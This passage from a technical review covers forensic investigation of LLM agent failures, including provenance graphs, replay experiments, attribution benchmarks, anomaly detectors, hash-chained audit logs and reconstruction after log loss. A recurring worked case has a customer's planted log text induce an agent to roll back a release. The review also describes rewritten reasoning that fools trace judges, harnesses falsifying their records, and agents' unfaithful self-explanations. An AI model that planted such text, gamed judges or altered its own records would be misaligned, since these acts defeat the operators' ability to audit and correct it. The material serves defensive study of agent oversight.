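| Conflict | The database's own record shows no dropped connections | Revision 9, in force since May, recommends the previous release |
| Authorship | A customer typed it into the order form | An engineer on the checkout team wrote it |

Each source fails at least one test. Either an attacker deceived the agent, or the runbook search returned an old revision and the attacker's text had no effect. The provenance signal for planted commands does not show which happened, because the number appears in both the attacker's text and the runbook.

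What the shop does next depends on the cause. If the log text was the cause, the shop has to keep customers' text away from the agent and look for the same claim elsewhere. If the old runbook was the cause, the shop has to repair its search index, or the next slow release will bring version 38 back.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph represents the run as nodes and links so that software can trace a failure to its cause. Wang et al.'s survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* uses two kinds of node: evidence units, such as documents, tool outputs and messages, and execution units, such as tool calls and reasoning steps. Each link has a direction and a type, which shows, for example, whether one item supports another or derives its content from it.

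A backward search starts at the harmful call v and collects every node u from which a path leads to v:

Back(v) = {u : a path leads from u to v}.

Searching backward from the rollback, an investigator reaches the approval, then the model's decision to ask for it, then the outputs in the model's context, and finally the customer's order that led to the log line. But because a model reads its whole context at every step, links that record only what was in the context lead back to all four outputs that preceded the approval request, including the harmless alarm. The investigator needs links between particular pieces of content, and the trace may not contain them.

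The investigator also has better evidence for some links than for others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues' study of how errors persist in whole runs, marks each dependency as observed, hypothesised or supported by an intervention. Before any replay, the links in the checkout run are as follows.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's order → log line | Recorded | The line contains the order's identifier |
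| Approval → rollback | Recorded | Both contain the same approval number |
| Log text → choice of version 38 | Inferred | The number and the reason match |
| Old runbook → choice of version 38 | Inferred | The number and the reason match |

A recorded link shows that content moved from one place to another, or that one event triggered another. An inferred link is a guess based on matching words, timing or a model's reading of the trace. To confirm that the agent's choice depended on the log text, someone has to change the text and observe a different choice.

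Records that link outputs to their inputs can still greatly shorten the search. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) built a harness that records which pieces of content went in and which came out whenever content moves, for instance from a tool result into the context or from the context into memory. They injected faults into 120 runs and searched backward through the records. This identified the exact faulty step in 98.3% of the runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls and 10.8% for OpenTelemetry-style spans. Without the identifiers that tie inputs to outputs, accuracy fell to 48.3%.

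Shah and Kathrotia designed the records and the faults together, so the records will probably help an investigator less with faults that nobody planned for. The overhead is small, however. A record took a median of 12 to 82 microseconds to write, depending on the type of transfer, and averaged about half a kilobyte.

### Replay with one piece of evidence changed

In a replay, the investigator restores the system to its state before a chosen step, changes part of what the agent reads, and lets the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about why an agent failed needs this kind of test, or at least a method that such tests have shown to be accurate. Someone who only reads the finished trace cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it.

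For example, the data from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs under attack, do not show that either online services or local sources are the more dangerous channel. In the tasks that could be classified, responses from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs where it succeeded, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success through online services were 1.15 times those for local sources, with an uncertainty range from 0.63 to 2.02.

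For the checkout incident, the investigator restores a copy of the shop to its state just before call 3, because the log text could have influenced everything after it. The model may answer differently each time, so each version runs ten times. Suppose the results are these:

| What the agent reads | Runs that roll back to version 38 |
|---|---|
| Planted log text and old runbook, as in the original | 9 of 10 |
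| Old runbook only; log text removed | 1 of 10 |
| Planted log text and current runbook | 8 of 10 |
| Current runbook; log text removed | 0 of 10 |

Removing the attacker's text from the log reduces the number of runs with the harmful choice from nine to one. If the text made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. Correcting the runbook changes the count by one run, which could easily be chance. The attacker's text was therefore the main cause, and the old runbook at most made the harmful choice slightly more likely.

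The last row would matter more if each source could mislead the agent alone. The first three rows might then all show 9 of 10. An investigator who removed one source at a time would see no change and wrongly clear both. One way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a source over every order in which the sources could arrive. Let v be the share of runs that end in the harmful call. For the log text, the value is

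φ(log) = ½ × {[v(log) − v(neither)] + [v(both) − v(runbook)]}.

With the results in the table, this is ½ × [(0.8 − 0) + (0.9 − 0.1)] = 0.8, and the runbook gets 0.1. If either source were enough on its own, each would get 0.45. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), the replay tool in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to detect such overlaps. The number of combinations doubles with each added source, so ten suspected sources would need 1,024 versions of the run, which makes it useful to narrow the list before replaying.

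Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change to an agent's history. The investigator can correct an error, as with the runbook. Replacing the suspect text with neutral text of the same length tests whether the agent reacted to the claim or just to a longer log. Moving the identical text to another source, such as an engineer's ticket, shows whether the apparent author mattered. In one experiment they cite, changing only the role attributed to a wrong claim raised models' correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Finally, the investigator can insert the suspect text into a sound run to see whether it causes the same failure.

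The starting point of a replay also determines what it measures. If the investigator cleans the history but leaves version 38 running, the agent sees records that don't match the running system. If the investigator removes the text just before call 5, the replay won't show whether the text affected the agent's earlier decision to open the runbook.

A copy restored from a snapshot can differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, and ran a fixed procedure from each, with no model involved. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers saved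 it, every copy matched the original. The final results had been the same all along, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

The first row of the checkout table, an unedited replay, is therefore a necessary control. If only 2 of 10 unedited runs had reproduced the rollback to 38, the other rows would be weak evidence of what caused it. Several automated tools already rerun altered histories. *DoVer* (2025) turns a guess about the faulty step into an edit and replays from there, and *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and checks whether the run then succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

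### Automated attribution on general tasks

Most research on automatic attribution has a model read the trace without replaying the run. The Who&When collection set the usual test in 2025, which requires a method to name the responsible agent and the exact step that human annotators marked as decisive. Shah and Kathrotia note that the best of the three original methods found the step in only 14.2% of cases.

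Zheng, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with recent models and a plain prompt (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Liao, Zhai and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, EMFA, and collected earlier results (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Short runs in the table average 9 steps and long runs 29.

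| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Original prompt with the whole trace, 2025 | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o, 2026 | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt, 2026 | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt, 2026 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt, 2026 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

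The original prompt did no better than chance at finding the step that caused the failure. Current models do far better, but they still miss the exact step in about half of the short runs and six in ten of the long ones. The models differ little from one another. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of 28 runs, in which case Opus 4.8 would lead Opus 5 by one run.

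EMFA gets similar accuracy from a much older model by imposing a procedure. It starts at the final wrong answer, traces the information behind it backward, and marks where errors enter, spread or disappear. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these it picks at most four candidate steps and prompts the model to identify which correction would have made the run succeed. The model does this by reasoning, so the causal links are still inferred. When Liao and colleagues removed the tracing of errors between steps, accuracy on long runs fell from 33% to 2%.

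All these scores depend on uncertain labels. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the annotated origin of the failure came earlier than the Who&When label in 37 of 88 runs. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids human judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators produced 12,326 failures by injecting one error into a successful run and keeping only the cases where the run then failed. But injection can leave marks that reveal where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the collection, choosing the last step that contains any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, so a method could score very well there without analysing what went wrong.

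Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replaced labels with replay. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the action and lets the original agent continue five times. The score subtracts the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its own action:

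repair = P(success | replacement action) − P(success | original action).

Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score of 13 models tested on 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The score also measures something slightly different from attribution, because an action late in a run can rescue the run without correcting the original cause.

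Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five models at intervening. It scored 14.5 points lower watching runs live than diagnosing the same runs afterwards. Operators shouldn't choose a live monitor by how well it diagnoses finished runs.

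### Attribution on operations tasks

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on operations. The researchers labelled 170 failed runs with the first error the agent did not recover from. Of these runs, 42 came from Flash, an agent that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose recurring incidents in production cloud services. Their method derives rules from the tool definitions and the earlier steps, checks each step against them, and passes the violations to a model that picks the decisive step.

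| Type of task | Failed runs | Median steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 82.5% |
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | about 36% |

Cloud incidents have only three steps to choose from, so a random guess is right about a third of the time, and the high score on them doesn't mean that operations failures are easier to explain. Each Flash step contains about eight smaller ones, so the investigator still has to search within the chosen step. A model without the rule checks already reached 80.2%, so the checks added little here.

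Identifying the cause was harder than finding the step. The tool chose the right category for 66% of the Flash failures. In one case, a query failed because its endpoint was faulty, but most of the rules concerned how the agent had written the query, which steered the model toward the wrong kind of error. The most common actual cause, in a third of the Flash runs, was the agent misreading a tool's output.

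None of the nine categories covers evidence planted by an attacker. If an agent believed the false log text in the checkout incident, its failure would have to be classed as something else, such as misreading output, even though the agent had read the text correctly. The 82.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about manipulated runs.

### Language models as judges, and anomaly detectors

LLM judges, which are language models that assess traces, tend to attribute failures to causes visible in the trace. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) used 102 failures that people had attributed either to the model or to the software path between the model and the tool. The path was at fault in 56. A judge that read the whole trace attributed 97 of the failures to the model and none to the path. The trace contained the call as the model had written it, but not what the tool received.

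Suppose faulty software had changed a request for version 41 into one for version 38. The agent trace would show version 41 while the shop ran version 38. The investigator would find the mismatch in the second stage of the procedure, when comparing the call with the deployment log, but a judge with only the agent trace could not find it.

Other tools search for anomalous runs before anyone knows that something went wrong. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 runs of general tool-use tasks and labelled those with problems, such as the agent ignoring an error or changing something before resolving an ambiguity. Of the runs that passed their task's own test, 9.3% had such a problem. They then compared three detectors on 2,646 runs, of which 14.8% were anomalous. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalous runs that the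 detector finds.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms among normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B without special training | 24% | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 29% | 81% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B trained on labelled runs | 66% | 81% | 7% |

The last column is derived from the other figures. All three detectors find the same share of anomalies, but the trained one raises far fewer false alarms. Part of GPT-5.4's weakness came from its instructions. In a separate test on 300 human-labeled runs, adding a written guide to the categories raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.29 to 0.56. A language model labeled the main test. Its labels matched the final human verdict on 93.3% of those 300 runs, so some apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

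A detector's recall means little without its false-alarm rate. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that its detector found 92% of the failures in Who&When, but that collection contains no successful runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have found 100%. On artificial data with equal numbers of normal and anomalous runs, its F1 scores were between 0.88 and 0.94. The ready-made detector in Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, assigns failures to more than 20 categories and filters them by the model's confidence, but its documentation gives no error rates for any confidence threshold.

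There is little real data to measure these rates on. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures when a failure becomes detectable, injects errors such as stale state because labelled real examples do not exist at scale.

### Why rare failures defeat single signals

Unsafe runs are probably much rarer in a working system than in these test sets. If a share π of runs is unsafe, and a signal has recall r and false-alarm rate f, its precision is

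precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

Suppose an operator has 10,000 traces, 50 of them from unsafe runs. A signal with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate flags 45 of the unsafe runs and 398 of the 9,950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 443 alerts are correct, a precision of about 10%.

The detectors from *OpenClawBench* would do worse at this base rate. If their recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the trained detector would raise about 720 false alerts and 41 correct ones, a precision of 5%. GPT-5.4's precision would be about 1%.

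The operator can require a second signal before anyone reviews a run. If that signal has 80% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate, and is independent of the first, both appear in 36 unsafe runs and about 16 safe ones. Precision rises to 69%, but recall falls to 72%, so the operator misses 14 unsafe runs instead of 5. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 22 minutes on each failed Flash run. At that rate, reviewing the 443 alerts from the first signal alone would take 162 hours, and reviewing the 52 from both would take about 19.

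But much of the gain disappears if the two signals tend to raise false alarms on the same runs. With correlation ρ between the false alarms, the chance that a safe run triggers both is

P(both | safe) = f² + ρ f(1 − f).

| Correlation ρ | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 54 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 207 | 15% |
| 1 | 398 | 8% |

The table holds the number of correct alerts at 36. Correlation between the signals on unsafe runs matters much less, because the number of those runs flagged by both signals must lie between 35 and 40. At ρ = 1, the second signal removes no false alerts and loses some correct ones, so the pair is worse than the first signal alone.

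Two signals that depend on the same circumstance are likely to be correlated. For example, old evidence and a missing re-read both appear whenever an engineer takes a long time to approve a harmless change. A credential from outside the task might be a better signal to combine with old evidence, since a slow approval does not cause it. The operator can check for correlation by counting how often both signals appear in runs already known to be safe. If each signal appears in 4% of safe runs and the two are independent, both should appear in about 16 of 10,000. If both appear in 90, the correlation is about 0.2, and the precision in this example falls from 69% to 28%.

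## When the trace is incomplete or misleading

A trace signal can appear only if the harness recorded the step behind it. If the shop saves storage by keeping a random tenth of its agent traces, it will keep about five of the 50 unsafe runs among 10,000. An attack through a stored note is even harder to reconstruct, because the chance of keeping both the March run and the June run is 1%. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping any part of a run that fed a stored memory for as long as the memory exists.

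### Steps and text that go missing

Truncation can remove the decisive line from a trace the operator kept. If a log search returns 60 rejected orders and the recorder saves only the first 20, the trace will omit a planted claim in the 41st, even though the model read it. An attacker can also flood the harness with events until the log buffer overflows.

In long runs, many harnesses replace older text in the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction kept on average only 17% of the constraints a user had set. An investigator who reads only the summary can't tell whether the user set a constraint that it omits. The full transcript includes the constraint but doesn't show whether it was still in the model's input when the agent broke it. The investigator therefore needs both, along with the time of each compaction.

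Deleted text can also still influence the model. Servers cache the model's internal state for text it has already processed. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, harnesses cancelled part of a run but the server kept the cached state. The cancelled text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained it.

Some actions bypass the recorded tools. An agent with a general command line can write and run a script, and the trace may contain the script's name but none of the requests it sent. One missing request can matter a great deal, since a single request deleted PocketOS's database.

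The harness can drop steps from the trace or add steps to it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness refuses the reply and records neither the reply nor the refusal. This or a similar refusal left gaps in 19 of 28 records in one set of runs. The refused calls never ran, but an investigator can't see what the model tried to do. In the Who&When collection, harnesses issued final answers that no agent had written.

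Finally, operators remove content from traces to protect privacy. If the shop blanks out customers' text in old ones, it also removes the text an attacker is most likely to have written.

### The agent's own explanation

After an incident, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. The model keeps no log of the computation behind an earlier step, so it composes a new explanation from the transcript and the wording of the question. A different model could write an equally fluent explanation from the same transcript. The PocketOS agent's account of its own intentions is an example of an explanation composed after the fact.

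*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected 603 explanations from six frontier models. Each model guessed which of several answers a 17-year-old had written, was told the right one, and then explained its guess. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in one version of the task it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. A convincing self-critical explanation therefore does not show that the model has identified why it guessed as it did.

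Reasoning that the harness records during the run is better evidence than an explanation written after the outcome is known, but it can still leave out what drove the action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which biased prompts led models to give plausible reasons that did not reflect their computation. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), faithfulness depends on how a cue reaches the model, so results for hints in a user's question may not hold for a line in a log. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the thinking text of open-weight models can diverge from their answers, which is a reason to keep both. Developers report that the reasoning of their newest models is harder to monitor.

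The measured rate of mismatch between an agent's stated decisions and its actions depends heavily on the method. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch rate differed about tenfold depending on whether software guessed the decision from free text or the agent marked it with an explicit tag. The high mismatch rates in ITBench may also depend on how the researchers identified mismatches. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by requiring the agent to label its decision before each write action.

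An agent's explanation can still serve as a hypothesis to test in a replay. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models that decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. Explanations produced by changing the input and observing the output were significantly more effective than the models' own, but producing them took far more tokens.

### Misleading the reader of a trace

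A language model that reads a trace also reads any hostile text in it. In the June run, the customer's field could have included a second false claim, that the security team had already reviewed the rollback. That claim could mislead the investigator's assistant even if the agent had ignored it.

The agent's reasoning can mislead a judge too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs of web tasks but left the actions and observations unchanged. This raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled judges more than changes of style did, and neither better prompts nor more computation for the judge solved the problem.

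Pandey and Bhujang took related measurements, but on security logs instead of agent traces and with only one old model. Without defences, planted text led the model to recommend no action in up to 39% of attacks. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers reduced this to at most 20%. They propose requiring the model to cite the fields behind any verdict that an entry is harmless, so that a person or program can check whether an outsider wrote those fields.

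Planted text can also mislead simple programs. In a replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line imitating a source label made a basic provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having the harness link each result to the call that produced it and ignore source labels inside the text.

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice when someone has altered the record. They copied 115 records from coding runs and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy. The human figures for altered records are majority verdicts of three annotators.

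| Reader | Named the fault in the run | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| People | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Gemini found the most alterations mainly because it treated everything as suspicious. The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model could not tell them from the originals side by side, so crude tampering may be easier to notice. The models also overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence was based on something other than the agent's own words.

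*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the false-alarm column is essential. Mohammadi injected faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of faulty runs. It flagged the corresponding clean runs equally often because its input was identical, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs. Nobody tried to deceive this judge, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on hostile traces.

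### What a hash chain can prove

The first protection is to store the trace where the agent can add records but not change or delete them. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could erase its own trace. Few systems go further. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found few reports of traces that reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires automatic event recording for high-risk systems but no cryptographic protection against tampering.

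A hash chain makes many changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the i-th record, ‖ joins two texts, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Three records from the June run could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

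| Record | Content | Previous hash | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log search, with the customer's claim about version 38 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Request to roll back to version 38, approved | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Rollback to version 38 | a94b | 20d7 |

Software verifies the chain by recomputing the hashes in order and reporting the first mismatch, as the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The next table shows what this check reveals with the chain alone and when another party also holds the last hash and the number of records.

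| What happened | Chain alone | With the last hash and count held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed the customer's claim from record 1 | Exposed: the text no longer gives 7c1e | Exposed |
| Someone deleted record 2 | Exposed: record 3 refers to a missing hash | Exposed |
| Someone deleted record 3 | Not exposed: records 1 and 2 form a valid chain | Exposed |
| Someone edited record 1 and recomputed every hash | Not exposed | Exposed: the last hash is not 20d7 |
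| The harness never recorded a further call | Not exposed | Not exposed |

*BioFirewall* (2026) explains the third row by showing that a valid chain stays valid when records are removed from its end. Including a secret key in the hash calculation stops an intruder without the key from recomputing the chain. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a keyed chain revealed the tampering in all 500 trials. Those trials covered edits, swaps, forgeries and deletions from the middle, but none removed the final record or gave the attacker the key.

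The operator must also decide how often to send the last hash to the other party. If it is sent hourly, an intruder who controls the log can rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests sending it after every privileged action in high-risk systems.

No schedule helps with the last row of the table. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own hash-chained record in 28 runs. It left out a reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in the other 14, and the chain verified every time. Signed workflows have the same weakness.

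### Pointers and hashes in place of full content

When the full content is in a separate store, the trace can hold a hash of each item beside its pointer. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand such records produces half a megabyte of them, and that a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte, not counting the separate store.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases old content but keeps its hash, so the hash chain still verifies. An investigator can then check a guess about what the deleted text said, for example by hashing a surviving copy of revision 6 of the runbook and comparing the result with the stored hash. But a customer's message can't be recovered from its hash if nobody kept a copy. Short values such as version numbers need a keyed hash, because otherwise anyone could find them by hashing every possible value.

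### Comparing the trace with an outside log

To find a missing step, the investigator needs a log that the harness did not write. Dai and colleagues built one by recording all traffic between harness and model, every process that started, and every file that changed. Software then compared this log with the harness's record, classifying items found only in the log as omissions and those found only in the record as inventions or changes.

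In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the team had named in advance. After the team extended the exceptions, it flagged one. All the tasks were coding runs of at most seven minutes, so an operator will probably need to spend time on similar exceptions for each new harness.

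Logs of model traffic are not enough on their own. In 14 further runs, the researchers had the harness change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the model traffic contained the same false results. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to alter, because it held the test program's own exit code. In the checkout incident, the deployment system's log serves the same purpose.

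*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a constructed case with three logs. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery, but the authorisation server has no matching approval. This email disproves the claim, provided that the server's log is complete. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so it is unknown whether a person approved it. A missing approval is evidence of a violation only if the log that should contain it has no gap. The gateway's log also can't show emails sent by a route that bypasses the gateway.

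### Auditing state transfers

Logs of outside systems show what an agent did but little about how evidence moved inside the harness. Shah and Kathrotia propose a hash-chained record at each of eight transfers: when the agent reads something, when the harness assembles the context, at each compaction, when the agent writes memories, when it merges them, at each action, when the harness restores an earlier state, and when one agent delegates to another. Each record lists the inputs and outputs by identifier and hash, their trust labels, the responsible person or component, any approval, and the checks that ran.

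In the March attack, these records would link the customer's ticket to the saved note, the note to the June context, and that context to the rollback. If a compaction had dropped a rule against version 38, the compaction record would show this too.

Besides locating faulty steps, Shah and Kathrotia tested whether the records show that a run contains a violation, using 120 sound runs and 120 with injected faults. Full transfer records revealed 98.3% of the faulty runs and a log of tool calls revealed 16.7%, both without false alarms. OpenTelemetry-style spans revealed 23.3% and produced false alarms on 35% of the sound runs, largely because they lacked lasting records of approvals. Fixed checks without a language model still detected 91.7% of the faulty runs, but they missed constraints that a summary had dropped while keeping all the identifiers.

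The design assumes that the harness keeps faithful records and that the operator can't rewrite the store. SWE-agent's missing replies show that even an unmodified harness can break the first assumption. Shah and Kathrotia also leave unrecorded side channels and flooding as open problems. Transfer records therefore complement an outside log but can't replace it.

### Reconstruction after someone wiped the logs

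When records are gone, an investigator can try to infer the missing steps from what remains. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on host logs, which record processes, files and network connections on computers under attack. It did not test agent traces.

In HunterAgent, a language model proposes a missing step, and a fixed program searches the surviving sources for a matching identifier, such as a network connection or a file number. Each step without a match adds to a running penalty. When the penalty exceeds a limit derived from normal activity, the search stops and reports insufficient evidence. The final report separates verified links from inferred ones. The table gives results on a public collection of simulated attacks from which the researchers removed part of the logs.

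| Logs removed | Precision of reconstructed links | Recall | Searches that reached the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |

With 70% of the logs removed, HunterAgent recovered only about a quarter of the attack, and about one in six of the links it reported was wrong. But it usually stopped instead of inventing the rest. An ordinary agent with the same search tools and model, GPT-4o, had a precision of only 46.0% with 30% of the logs removed, and 62.3% of its reconstructed paths contained a physically impossible step, compared with 7.0% of HunterAgent's.

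The method needs at least one relevant source that the attacker has not wiped or falsified. When the researchers added false network records at 5% of the normal volume, precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, while recall hardly changed. For an agent trace, the surviving sources could be the deployment log, the approval system and the model provider's copies of each call. An investigator would have to check that the attacker could not write to them.
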